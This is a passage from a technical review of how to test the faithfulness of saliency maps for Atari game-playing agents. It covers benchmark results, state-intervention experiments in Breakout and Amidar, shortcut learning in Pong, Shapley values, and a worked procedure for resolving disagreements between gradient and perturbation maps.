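| GradientSHAP | 0.260 / 0.114 | 0.655 / 0.153 | 1.755 / 2.453 | 0.384 / 1.164 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 / 0.128 | 0.652 / 0.169 | 1.812 / 2.213 | 0.364 / 0.770 |
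| SARFA | 0.253 / 0.147 | 0.270 / 0.148 | 1.225 / 2.375 | 0.991 / 1.500 |
| Blur | 0.258 / 0.148 | 0.387 / 0.150 | 1.370 / 2.346 | 0.621 / 1.077 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are significantly more faithful than perturbation methods, and a gradient-based method scored best in each of the eight comparisons. But perturbation methods sometimes scored better than other gradient-based methods. When important Breakout pixels were set to zero, two perturbation methods, SARFA and blur, scored better than integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. When noise was added to important Pong pixels, SARFA and blur scored better than DeepSHAP and integrated gradients.

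The tests also favour gradient-based methods in several ways. The response to small noise is something close to a slope, which is what a gradient measures. Zeroing pixels suits integrated gradients if, as is common, its baseline was black. Where a method can give negative scores, Xiong and colleagues ranked the pixels by both signed and absolute score and reported the better result. They ranked pixels only one way for Blur and SARFA, because they treat those methods' scores as always positive.

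Some of the Pong results barely test the maps. Even when the zeroed pixels were ones the map rated unimportant, the agent kept its action only about 15% to 17% of the time, roughly what it would score by choosing among Pong's six actions at random. Zeroing pixels scatters dark specks over Pong's brown background, and the agent presumably can't cope with the altered screen, whichever map chose the pixels.

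The benchmark gives some support for gradient-based methods in Breakout, where they lead by a large margin when unimportant pixels are altered. It doesn't show whether a plain Jacobian map would do as well. The benchmark also measures stability, meaning how little a map changes after a small change to the frame, and DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were the most stable. Stability doesn't establish fidelity, because a map that never changed would be perfectly stable but would fail the weight-randomisation check.

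### Several fills and better baselines

The simplest remedy for circularity is to repeat the test with several fills. Huber and colleagues did this because *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, a 2020 paper by Tomsett and colleagues, found that such tests can be unreliable for image classifiers and depend on details like the fill. Tomsett and colleagues recommend running several versions and trying to understand why they disagree. They also suggest a low standard deviation across images as an early sign of a reliable test, though a useless test that gave every map the same score would also have a low standard deviation.

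A comparison between a gradient map and a perturbation map should include at least one test with a fill that neither map used. If one map scores higher with its own fill but lower with all the others, its advantage probably comes from the fill. If it also scores higher with unrelated fills, the evidence for it is much stronger. Averaging the results into one score would hide this difference.

The fill also affects which sign of gradient the test favours. *A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that "deleting" a pixel really means giving it another value. In its experiments on image classifiers, replacing pixels with black favoured maps of positive gradients, and replacing them with white favoured maps of negative ones. This is to be expected, since darkening a pixel lowers the output where the gradient is positive, and brightening it lowers the output where the gradient is negative.

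A random baseline shows whether a test can distinguish a map from chance. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how easily a test can fail to do this. They ran deletion tests, in which lower scores are better, on a breast MRI classifier. When they filled the deleted areas with black, the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and random rankings scored 0.355, so the test barely distinguished the methods from chance.

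Poolpol and colleagues then used attention masking, which removes a patch from the network's computation without painting over it. The random score was now 0.512, and the two best methods scored 0.336. The order of the best methods also depended on the technique used to remove patches. They tested a single medical classifier with 57% accuracy, so the ranking may not apply elsewhere. Attention masking needs a transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches. The usual convolutional Atari policy has no equivalent way to drop a patch.

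The result also depends on the kind of random map used. Huber and colleagues' random maps rank each pixel independently, so the test reveals scattered dots, and a whole ball or paddle appears only late. A smooth map can beat this baseline just by revealing pixels in clumps. Smooth random maps would be a fairer comparison for blur or RISE maps. The saliency map of an unrelated frame, or a map of the frame's edges, would be harder to beat.

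Combining several measures doesn't remove the problem. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *DeepFaith* that different fidelity measures often give conflicting results. They put ten of them, including insertion and deletion, into one mathematical framework and train a network to produce maps that do well on all ten. They argue that, for a given fill, a map is optimal on all ten measures if its total score for every set of pixels follows the effect of removing that set as closely as possible.

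The argument assumes that such a map exists, but redundancy can rule it out. Suppose that removing either of two objects alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the output by 1. Removing a third object lowers the output by 0.5 and removing a fourth lowers it by 0.3, each independently of the other objects. The third and fourth objects must each score higher than either redundant object, so their total score must be higher than the redundant pair's. But removing them together lowers the output by only 0.8, less than removing the redundant pair does. No set of scores for single objects gets all these comparisons right, so two tests can disagree about which map is best even when they use the same fill.

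### Realistic fills and retraining

A half-covered game screen is unlike anything the policy saw in training. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) warns that this shift makes insertion and deletion scores unreliable and often makes poor maps look better than good ones. Filling the covered area with realistic pixels reduces the shift. Poolpol and colleagues mention ROAD as a response to the distortions that fixed fill colours cause. This method replaces pixels with values closer to those in the original data. Pixels from a clean picture of the game's background serve the same purpose.

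Even a realistic fill can produce a screen that the game never shows, such as a Breakout frame with half a paddle and no ball. A fill that copies nearby colours may also leave enough of an object for the policy to recognise it, and a generative model may paint the ball back in. To ensure that the game could produce the whole screen, the researcher has to edit the game's state instead of its pixels.

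One way to handle unfamiliar images is to retrain on them. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes the most salient pixels from the images and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the map marked useful pixels, the new classifier should do worse. Several saliency methods did little better than random rankings of the pixels.

This test has a fundamental limit for a trained policy, because the retrained network isn't the one the map explains. If a Pong screen showed a second ball that revealed the same position as the first, but the policy used only the first, a faithful map would mark only the first. After that ball was removed, a new policy could learn to use the second and play just as well, so the test would wrongly count against the map. Retraining measures how much information the marked pixels carry that the other pixels don't, but fidelity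 depends on which pixels the original network uses.

Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Each saliency method needs its own retrained agents, with several random seeds because training results vary, and a new saliency map for every frame an agent sees. A retrained agent may also play differently and reach different screens. Training a new network to imitate the original policy on a fixed set of masked frames would take less compute and keep the screens the same, but the result would still apply to the new network rather than the original.

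## Testing a map by changing the game

A map can reflect the network accurately and still mislead people about how the agent plays. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, computed saliency maps for Pong agents trained with PPO and DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

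The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and their heights have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can play well by copying the opponent's paddle. Scores also collapsed when the opponent stood still after each return and its height no longer matched the ball's. Agents don't need the opponent's position to play, since those that received a list of objects without the opponent learned to play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible paddle.

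The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, since hiding it ruined the agents' play, although Delfosse and colleagues think these results call the maps' faithfulness into question. The mistake was to assume that an agent whose map marks the ball must be following the ball. Suppose an agent steers towards a height equal to 0.9 times the opponent's height plus 0.1 times the ball's. A faithful map marks both objects, but in normal play the agent moves almost exactly as if it followed the ball alone, so only a change to the game can distinguish the two strategies.

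### Editing the state instead of the pixels

A game stores variables, such as the position of each enemy, the score and the remaining bricks, and draws the screen from them. The policy chooses a move based on the screen, and the move changes the variables. A state intervention changes a variable before the game draws the screen, whereas blurring or covering part of the image changes the screen after it has been drawn.

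Painting over an enemy hides it from the agent, but the enemy stays in the game and can still kill the player. Deleting it from the game state removes the danger too. A state edit can also replace one digit of the score with another, which neither a derivative nor a patch can test. Since the game continues from the edited state, the experimenter can watch how the agent behaves over hundreds of moves.

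Atrey and colleagues sort edits by what they leave unchanged. Most saliency methods use "distortions", which change pixels without changing the game state. A "semantics-preserving" edit changes the state but keeps the concept that the claim is about. For example, if a Breakout wall has a tunnel, its mirror image does too. A "fat-hand" edit accidentally changes the concept or something else that matters. Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on the claim, so the researcher has to state the claim before choosing the edit.

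The original Atari source code isn't public, so Atrey and colleagues used *ToyBox* (2018), a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets experimenters set the state directly.

### A template for testable claims

Atrey and colleagues propose that researchers write their claims in a standard form:

{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

They filled in the template for three claims of their own, based on watching saliency maps over several episodes:

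| Game | Salient concept | What the agent has learned | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Bricks | To identify a partly complete tunnel | It moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel |
| Amidar | Score | To use the score as a guide to the board | It follows similar paths in different games |
| Amidar | Enemy | To identify enemies close to it | It avoids collisions |

The template requires the researcher to say what the agent should do if the claim is true. It also suggests moving a tunnel as a test, since the saliency should move with it if the policy recognises tunnels as such. Atrey and colleagues measure an object's saliency as the average saliency in a box around it.

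Their survey found that researchers rarely ran such tests. From 90 papers that cited saliency methods, they collected the 46 claims mentioned earlier:

| | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Attention maps | Jacobian maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 5 | 11 | 9 | 21 |
| Claims that explain behaviour | 4 | 9 | 8 | 19 |
| Claims tested further | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Seventeen of the 21 Jacobian claims come from one paper by Yang and colleagues, so the survey is less representative of Jacobian-map users in general than it appears from the table. Counting by paper gives a similar result, though, since only two of the 11 papers tested any claim.

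In one of those two papers, Annasamy and Sycara's maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet right beside its usual route. The agent passed the pellet by and moved as it had in training. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the far left and failed to clear them. In the other paper, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They watched it play, and it died mostly by suffocation. All three tests supported the claims, but researchers may be less likely to publish a claim that failed its test.

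### Moving Breakout's bricks

For their own tests, Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar with A2C. In Breakout, they took a frame in which a tunnel through the bricks was salient and shifted the brick wall. The tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right in that frame, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. They then mirrored the bricks, with and without the ball and paddle. The saliency around the tunnel did not move with it in any of these tests.

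They conclude that the saliency depended on the tunnel's location, which rules out the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. The agent could still have learned to aim at a tunnel in the usual place. That would not be surprising, because the layers after the convolutions have separate weights for each part of the screen, so training with tunnels on only one side does not teach the network to respond the same way to tunnels on the other.

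The evidence for this case is a few blur maps, with no measurements of the difference and no Jacobian or object maps. It also doesn't test the claimed behaviour. Letting the game run on from the edited frame would have shown whether the agent sent the ball towards the new tunnel.

### Altering Amidar's score

Amidar is deterministic, so the agent might have learned to use the highly salient score display as a clock for working out which part of its route comes next. Atrey and colleagues edited the score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 time steps of each episode, averaging over 50 samples.

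The edits reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early. The text describes only the two edits that changed the score erratically as harmful. Yet saliency on the score followed nearly the same course as in the unedited game. The main text shows this with object maps, and the appendix reports similar trends for perturbation and Jacobian maps.

The appendix also compares the methods on the same agent. For each edit, the researchers correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency on the score. Atrey and colleagues give these correlations:

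| Edit to the score | Object | Perturbation | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Random value from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| Fixed at a value from 0 to 200 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.26 |

Jacobian maps have the highest correlation for three of the four edits, and perturbation maps have slightly negative correlations for all four. But even the highest correlation, 0.29, accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

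The main text describes the object-map correlations as insignificant for all but one edit. The appendix table gives the opposite result, with p-values of 0.00015 or less for three edits and 0.20 only for the fixed score. Neither version is strong evidence, because the p-values match a calculation that treats all 1,000 time steps as independent, even though the total reward barely changes from one step to the next.

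Deaths also complicate the comparison. When an agent died, the researchers kept its last reward for the remaining steps and set the saliency to zero. An early death therefore changes both measures, which can produce a correlation unrelated to how the agent used the score.

A higher correlation also doesn't show that a map is more faithful. Suppose a logit rises by 0.01 for every point in the displayed score. The logit is equally sensitive to the score whether the score is right or wrong, so a faithful measure of sensitivity doesn't change when someone falsifies it, even though the agent's moves may change a great deal. A perfectly faithful map would then have no correlation with the loss of reward.

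The results support the claim that the policy depends on the score display, since the display was salient and changing it hurt the agent's performance. They don't show that the agent uses the score as a clock. If it did, freezing the score should badly disrupt its play, but the paper's text doesn't list the fixed score among the harmful edits. Recording the agent's path under each edit would test the clock explanation more directly than measuring its total reward.

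### Moving Amidar's enemies

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Blur and Jacobian maps showed a weak trend consistent with this in ordinary play. Atrey and colleagues then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured their saliency again. The table gives the range of correlations between distance and saliency across the five enemies. Negative values mean closer enemies were more salient.

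| Map | Ordinary play | After moving enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Object | −0.30 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.04 |
| Perturbation | −0.32 to −0.19 | −0.13 to 0.13 |
| Jacobian | −0.15 to −0.06 | 0 for every enemy |

The main text again reports only object maps, with the other two in the appendix. The −0.30 for object maps is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would fit the reported p-value of 0.35 in a sample of 1,000 frames.

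The Jacobian zeros need even more caution. The appendix lists the slope, the correlation and the p-value as 0 for all five enemies. A correlation of exactly zero would have a p-value of 1, so these can't all be measured results. The recorded saliency may never have varied, in which case the correlation is undefined. The zeros look more like missing data than like evidence for Atrey and colleagues' suggestion that distance has no effect on Jacobian saliency.

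In the perturbation results, the trend nearly disappeared or reversed for four of the enemies. It remained only for the enemy that was most often salient (correlation −0.13, p = 0.01). This counts against the explanation that the trend arises because a blur centred on a nearby enemy also covers the player. That overlap should raise a nearby enemy's saliency however the enemy got there. The overlap could still matter at very short distances, and a correlation over the whole board might miss that effect.

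Two saliency maps can show the same trend because both reflect the same coincidence in the recorded episode. For instance, enemies might happen to come close at moments when the policy is sensitive to everything on the screen. The Jacobian and blur maps agreed in ordinary play, and a researcher who compared only those might have taken the agreement as support for the claim. Moving the enemies removes the coincidence, but applying a third method to the same frames would not.

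The experiment doesn't test whether the agent avoids enemies, though. It also measures distance as the horizontal plus the vertical gap, while Amidar's enemies can move only along the tracks. An enemy a few pixels away on a separate track may have to travel a long way to reach the agent, so a policy that responds to real danger could show little correlation with this measure.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a copy of Amidar in which the enemies follow a fixed timetable that mimics the original game. When every game starts the same way, an agent can avoid the enemies by memorising when to move, so it may not need to watch them.

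### Objections to the experiments

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas about an agent but can't by themselves explain its behaviour. Their experiments support this as a warning, but cover only three claims, two games and one training algorithm, so they can't show how often claims based on saliency maps are wrong. The researchers call their choice of model arbitrary and say they are studying methods of explanation, so a different agent might well have passed some of the tests.

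Reward is also a coarse measure of behaviour. Two agents can take different routes and collect the same reward, and one unlucky turn early in a game can deprive an agent of everything it would have earned later. Researchers would learn more about an agent's strategy from its route, its cause of death, or the first move that differs from the unedited game.

A more serious problem is that edited states may be unfamiliar to the agent. Its saliency map might then change because the network responds erratically, even if the claim about its normal play is true. In experiments by Witty and colleagues, filling in a single line segment of the Amidar board before play began cut a trained agent's reward by a factor of about ten, although the edit should have made the level slightly easier. After such edits, or after a change of starting position, agents mostly stood still.

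The altered boards were playable. Witty and colleagues trained new agents on boards with a few segments already filled in, and those agents reached 77% of the original agent's normal reward. Agents trained with random starting positions reached 90%. The failures therefore came mainly from what the original agent had learned. In the worst of these states, the activations in its last hidden layer were also far from any produced by its training data.

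That distance is a useful check. If an edited frame produces last-layer activity unlike any from ordinary play, a changed saliency map is weak evidence against a claim. Another check is to make an unrelated edit of similar size. If shifting a harmless decoration changes the map as much as shifting the tunnel does, the map's change has little to do with tunnels.

Witty and colleagues ran their Amidar tests on Q-networks, so the A2C agents may have coped better or worse. Some of the score edits do look risky, because a display that starts at 3,000 may show numbers the agent never reached in training, and a score that jumps at random can look different in each frame of a stack. Moving an enemy causes the same problem unless the experimenter also redraws the older frames, which still show it in its previous place. A policy with memory units also stores the old position, and Atrey and colleagues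 warn that repeated edits would not work well for such agents.

### Later intervention studies

Later researchers have edited many more games but have rarely compared saliency maps before and after the edits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduces HackAtari, which overwrites values in the memory of the original Atari games. It offers more than 224 variations across over 33 games, including the Pong variation in which the opponent stands still. In one variation of Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, all the cars are stationary.

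Blüml and colleagues chose mostly edits that make a game easier, so that extra difficulty could not explain a drop in score. They checked this with about 130 people, each of whom practised one game and then played a variation of it. People improved in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of them, and the other algorithms did worse.

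They conclude that agents rely on shortcuts, and argue that saliency maps can show which regions matter but only changing the game can expose the reasoning. The human results rule out difficulty as the main cause but not unfamiliarity, since people know what a parked car is and a Freeway agent has never seen one. A lower score also doesn't identify the shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues found the one in Pong because they had also built an agent whose decisions they could read as a tree of simple rules, and the tree compared the heights of the two paddles.

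There is also evidence that saliency can predict behaviour when the claim is narrow. In the tests by Beylier and colleagues described earlier, saliency matched both the agents' choice between two Pong balls and their response to recoloured Breakout bricks. These claims concern only how much groups of agents rely on an object, averaged over many frames, and not whether an agent aims, plans or understands what the object is for. That may be why they held up better than the claims about Amidar and Breakout.

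Editing games has become easier since the original experiments. *JAXtari* (2026) combines fast simulation, editable games and direct access to game state, which earlier Atari tools mostly offered separately. Researchers mainly use such edits to test how well agents generalise. For example, *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 Atari games and then tests them on HackAtari variations. No later study seems to have repeated Atrey and colleagues' comparison of Jacobian, perturbation and object maps on edited game states, and Saulières still refers readers to their work for a detailed analysis of saliency maps in reinforcement learning.

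## Resolving a disagreement step by step

The main example in this section and its numbers are invented. A policy without memory units plays Breakout from a stack of four 80 × 80 grey frames. On one frame, it moves the paddle left. The ball is one white pixel on a black background, well below the bricks. The Jacobian map is black at the ball, but the blur map is brightest there. The researcher wants to know whether the policy uses the ball to choose this move.

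The checks run roughly from the least effort to the most, and any of them may settle the matter.

### Checks that need little work

The researcher starts with the code that made the maps. The Jacobian map shows the signed derivatives of the logit for "left", averaged over the four frames. The blur map measures the change in all the logits together when only the newest frame is blurred. To make the maps comparable, the researcher recomputes both for a single output *s*, the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right", which is 1 on the intact frame. The blur patch now follows the ball through all four frames, and the Jacobian map has a separate layer for each frame. The ball is still black in every layer of the Jacobian map and still the brightest spot in the blur map.

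The next step is to check the raw numbers, before any capping or rescaling. They show that the display exaggerated the disagreement but did not cause it. The derivative at the ball is exactly zero, so no brightness setting could make the ball visible. Blurring the ball lowers *s* by 1, and blurring the paddle lowers it by 0.3. Because the blur score squares these changes, the ball looks 11 times as important as the paddle, although its effect on *s* is only about three times as large.

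The researcher can try another fill and patch size in only a few runs by testing the ball's region alone. Black patches with sides of 3 and 9 pixels both lower *s* to 0.05. If only the larger patch had lowered *s*, the effect might have come from something else it covered. Region size also matters when comparing methods. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares a pixel-gradient map for Ms. Pac-Man with a map made by removing whole objects, and favors the object map because it is clearer. But the two maps differ in region size as well as method, so the comparison can't show which of these made the object map clearer.

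*IG2* (2024), a paper on integrated gradients and related methods, notes that researchers have not agreed on the best baseline image. Using the same image for both kinds of map at least removes one reason for them to differ. Dai and colleagues used the average frame as a fill, and it also improved their integrated gradients.

The last check is SmoothGrad. Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With these settings, the Breakout map is still black at the ball, so the output is probably flat over a range wider than the noise.

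### Removing the ball by degrees

Partial removal comes last, even though it needs only three more forward passes for this region, because its result means little while the output, the frames or the fill is still in doubt.

The researcher blends the original region into the removed one by scaling the blur mask:

*I*(α) = (1 − α*M*) · *I* + α*M* · *A*

The frame *I*, blurred copy *A* and mask *M* are those of the blur method, and α is the fraction removed. The same blend applies to all four frames. At α = 0 the ball is intact, at 0.5 it has about half its brightness, and at 1 the blur is complete. The outputs are:

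| Ball removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output *s* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The slope at the start is zero, so dimming the ball slightly has no effect on the policy's preference for "left". The Jacobian map is therefore correct about tiny changes, while the blur map is correct about full removal, which eliminates that preference.

Adding up the slopes along the curve connects the two maps. Over the four quarters of the path, the average slopes are 0, 0, −1 and −3. Multiplying each by 0.25 and adding them gives −1, which is the total change in output. In general,

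*s*(1) − *s*(0) = ∫ (d*s*/dα) dα, for α from 0 to 1

and at each point on the path

d*s*/dα = Σ *g*(*i*, α) · *M*(*i*) · (*A*(*i*) − *I*(*i*)), summed over all pixels *i*

where *g*(*i*, α) is the derivative of *s* with respect to pixel *i* in the partly removed image. This is the completeness property of Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients, with the blurred image as the baseline. For this region and this fill, the gradient and perturbation methods therefore agree once the gradient covers the whole path.

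The test is to compute the slopes with backward passes, for example at 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5% of the path, and compare their average with the measured change. Slopes calculated from the recorded outputs always add up correctly, so they don't test anything. If the backward-pass average doesn't match the measured change, the path needs more steps or the code has an error, such as using a different output in each calculation. Guided backpropagation can fail this test even when the code is correct, because its scores aren't derivatives.

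The shape of the curve also depends on how the object is removed. Fading a large object evenly and covering it from one side would produce the same total change, but the outputs along the way might differ. A point labeled "50% removed" is therefore halfway through the edit, but the policy may not have lost half of the evidence it uses.

Five points can also miss a brief jump between them. If the outputs were 1, 0.2, 1.4, −0.3 and 0.9, the total change would be only −0.1, but the half-faded images would clearly be disrupting the policy. The starting slope and the total drop both describe such a curve poorly.

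### Curves under cancellation and redundancy

Other causes of disagreement produce other curves. For cancellation, take the output 1 + 5*x*₁ − 5*x*₂, where both pixels have a brightness of 0.2 on a black background. For redundancy, take the larger of two objects' contributions, *p* = 1 and *q* = 0.9. Fading each region to black gives:

| What the researcher removes | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
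|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation: both pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancellation: *x*₁ alone | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Redundancy: *p* alone | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Redundancy: *q* alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy: *p* and *q* | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A flat curve can mean cancellation, redundancy or that the policy doesn't use the region. The Jacobian map helps identify cancellation, because both pixels are bright in it. Removing one pixel at a time then confirms the cancellation.

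If *p* and *q* are redundant, the curve for *p* starts to fall and then levels off as *q* takes over. The curve for *q* is flat and its derivative is zero, so testing *q* alone cannot show that it matters.

A straight line means the slope at the start predicts the whole drop. If the maps still differ, it is because they weight the slopes differently, for example by each object's contrast with its background or by the size of the patch.

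### Removing two regions together

Joint removal is necessary when two regions might carry the same information. In the redundancy example, the single removals account for only 0.1 of the total drop of 1.

Testing pairs is worth trying when the curve falls and then levels off, or when the agent's play seems to depend on something that neither map marks. Testing every pair of positions in a 256-position blur map would take 32,640 runs, but five labelled objects (ball, paddle, bricks, score and remaining lives) have only ten pairs, so it makes sense to start with the objects.

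RISE and LIME already use joint removal. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, one version of LIME came first or second on all four Breakout insertion scores. Redundancy between regions might explain this, but LIME also uses differently shaped regions and fits a linear model, so the result is only weak evidence that joint removal was the reason.

### Shapley values for policies

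Shapley values extend joint removal to every combination of regions. The researcher starts from an empty screen, adds the regions one at a time, and records how much each addition changes the output. A region's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

In the redundancy example, *p* adds 1 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes after *q*, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. *q* adds 0.9 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after *p*, so its value is 0.45. Both objects get credit, and the values add up to the total change of 1.

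Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party's Shapley value is one third. If all three parties support a motion, removing any one of them doesn't change the result, so a perturbation map that removed one party at a time would be blank.

Shapley values don't show whether two objects are redundant, though. Two independent objects that add 0.55 and 0.45 to the output would get the same values as *p* and *q*, but removing either one would lower the output by the full amount it adds. The researcher should report the joint removals as well.

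The number of combinations doubles with each region. Five objects need 32 images, but 36 features would need about 69 billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* trains a neural network to estimate the values instead. The estimates came close to the exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The method also ran on versions with up to 36 features, where nobody could check its accuracy against exact values. The paper describes continuous state spaces as a key challenge, because recorded experience covers too little of a high-dimensional space. Pixel-based policies have a similar problem because they have thousands of inputs, and very few recorded frames match on most of them.

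Computing Shapley values also requires a fill for the hidden features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, criticise earlier studies for applying the standard SHAP software package to policies and value functions. SHAP treats features as independent, so it can combine them into states that never occur. They instead average the policy's output over states that the agent visits and that match the visible features.

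Filling the hidden region from matching states avoids unfamiliar inputs but can give credit to an object the network doesn't use. Suppose a Pong policy uses only the ball, and the opponent's paddle is always at the ball's height. When the ball is hidden, every matching state has the ball at the height of the visible paddle, so the output doesn't change. The ball and the paddle each get half the credit. A fixed fill is better for finding out what the network uses, even though it produces unfamiliar images.

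The choice of output to explain also matters. In a grid world where the best action is always "north", Beechey and colleagues' method gives the agent's row a Shapley value of −0.5 when explaining the Q-value, because the row affects the predicted reward even though it never affects the action.

The Atari studies that use Shapley values don't settle disagreements between pixel maps. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) computes them for whole game objects, but from a surrogate model trained to imitate the agent. In Breakout, the first three levels of its decision tree all concern the paddle. A surrogate can match an agent's moves while using different information, so the tree doesn't show how much the agent's network depends on the ball. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies SHAP to 16 features extracted by a convolutional network. One of its Ms.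 Pac-Man agents took the same action throughout, and the SHAP values for that agent were correctly close to zero. But the features are not regions of the screen, so the values can't show whether a particular object matters.

### Checking that the drop is real

The blurred Breakout frame may have lowered the output because it looked unfamiliar, not because the ball was missing. The researcher therefore recomputes the curve with a black fill instead of a blur and gets 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.05. The output still drops, so the original drop was probably not an artefact of blurring.

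The researcher next performs a state intervention, moving the ball from the left of the paddle to the right and letting the game redraw all four frames. If the policy uses the ball's position, its output should now favor "right", and it does, changing from 1 to −0.9. As a control, the researcher changes one digit of the score, and the output changes only from 1 to 0.98.

Moving the ball is a better test than deleting it, because the game stays in normal play. In Breakout, there is no ball on the screen between a miss and the next serve, so the policy may have learned a special response to the ball's absence.

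A researcher who can't edit the game can sometimes make the same change by altering pixels. Atrey and colleagues note that this would be possible for their Breakout edits, though more tedious. On a black background, it means cutting out the ball and pasting it elsewhere in each frame of the stack.

In this case, we conclude that the policy uses the ball to choose "left". The blur map is the right one for determining whether the policy uses the ball. The Jacobian map correctly shows that small changes in the ball's brightness don't matter, and would be the better choice for studying sensitivity to such changes.

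This conclusion doesn't show that the ball affects the agent's score on this frame. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a traveller who reaches a junction where both routes are equally short and turns left because of a road sign. The sign determines the turn but doesn't change the length of the journey.

Suppose instead that, in the last checks, the black fill had left the output at 0.95 and moving the ball had left it at 1. The blur map would have measured a real response, but to a smear that never appears in the game. The Jacobian map would have ruled out only a response to tiny changes. Neither map should be used to explain the agent's move in that case, and the state intervention would be evidence that the policy doesn't use the ball's position on this frame.

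### Choosing which map to use

Parts of this procedure have precedents. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) is an early account of integrated gradients. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) plots an image classifier's logit along the path from the baseline to the image, the closest published equivalent of the partial-removal curve. The memory test by Greydanus and colleagues gives one point near the start of such a curve. In reinforcement learning, *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses path gradients to divide Q-values among agents, and *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses them to divide a change in expected reward among parts of a network's internal representation. Neither uses them to compare saliency maps of a screen.

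No published study seems to have used a full curve to resolve a disagreement between two maps of a game policy. The rule that the slopes add up to the total change is a mathematical result, but the order of the checks and the diagnoses in the table come from reasoning about small examples, and nobody seems to have validated them on trained policies. Several causes can affect the same region at once, so a real curve may not fit any one row neatly.

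| Pattern | Likely cause | Deciding test | Which map to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maps agree once their outputs and frames match | They explained different things | Recompute both maps | Either |
| The raw values agree but the pictures don't | Scaling, capping or squaring | Compare the raw values | Either, with the same display |
| Jacobian dark, perturbation bright; curve flat, then falling | Saturation | Partial removal | Perturbation for the effect of removal; Jacobian for tiny changes |
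| Jacobian bright, perturbation dark; curve flat | Cancellation | Remove the parts separately | Jacobian for sensitivity to single pixels; perturbation for loss of the whole region |
| Same objects marked in a different order; curve straight | Contrast or patch size | Multiply the slopes by the pixel changes and add them up | Jacobian for sensitivity; perturbation for the effect of removal |
| Curve levels off early, or both maps are dark where the agent seems to depend on something | Redundancy | Remove the regions together | Neither; use joint removal, with Shapley values to divide the credit |
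| Drop appears with only one fill, or the curve is erratic | Unfamiliar image | Second fill, then a state intervention | Neither, unless the intervention supports one |
| Both maps bright, but the claim is about strategy | The maps don't test strategy | State intervention, followed by further play | Neither alone |
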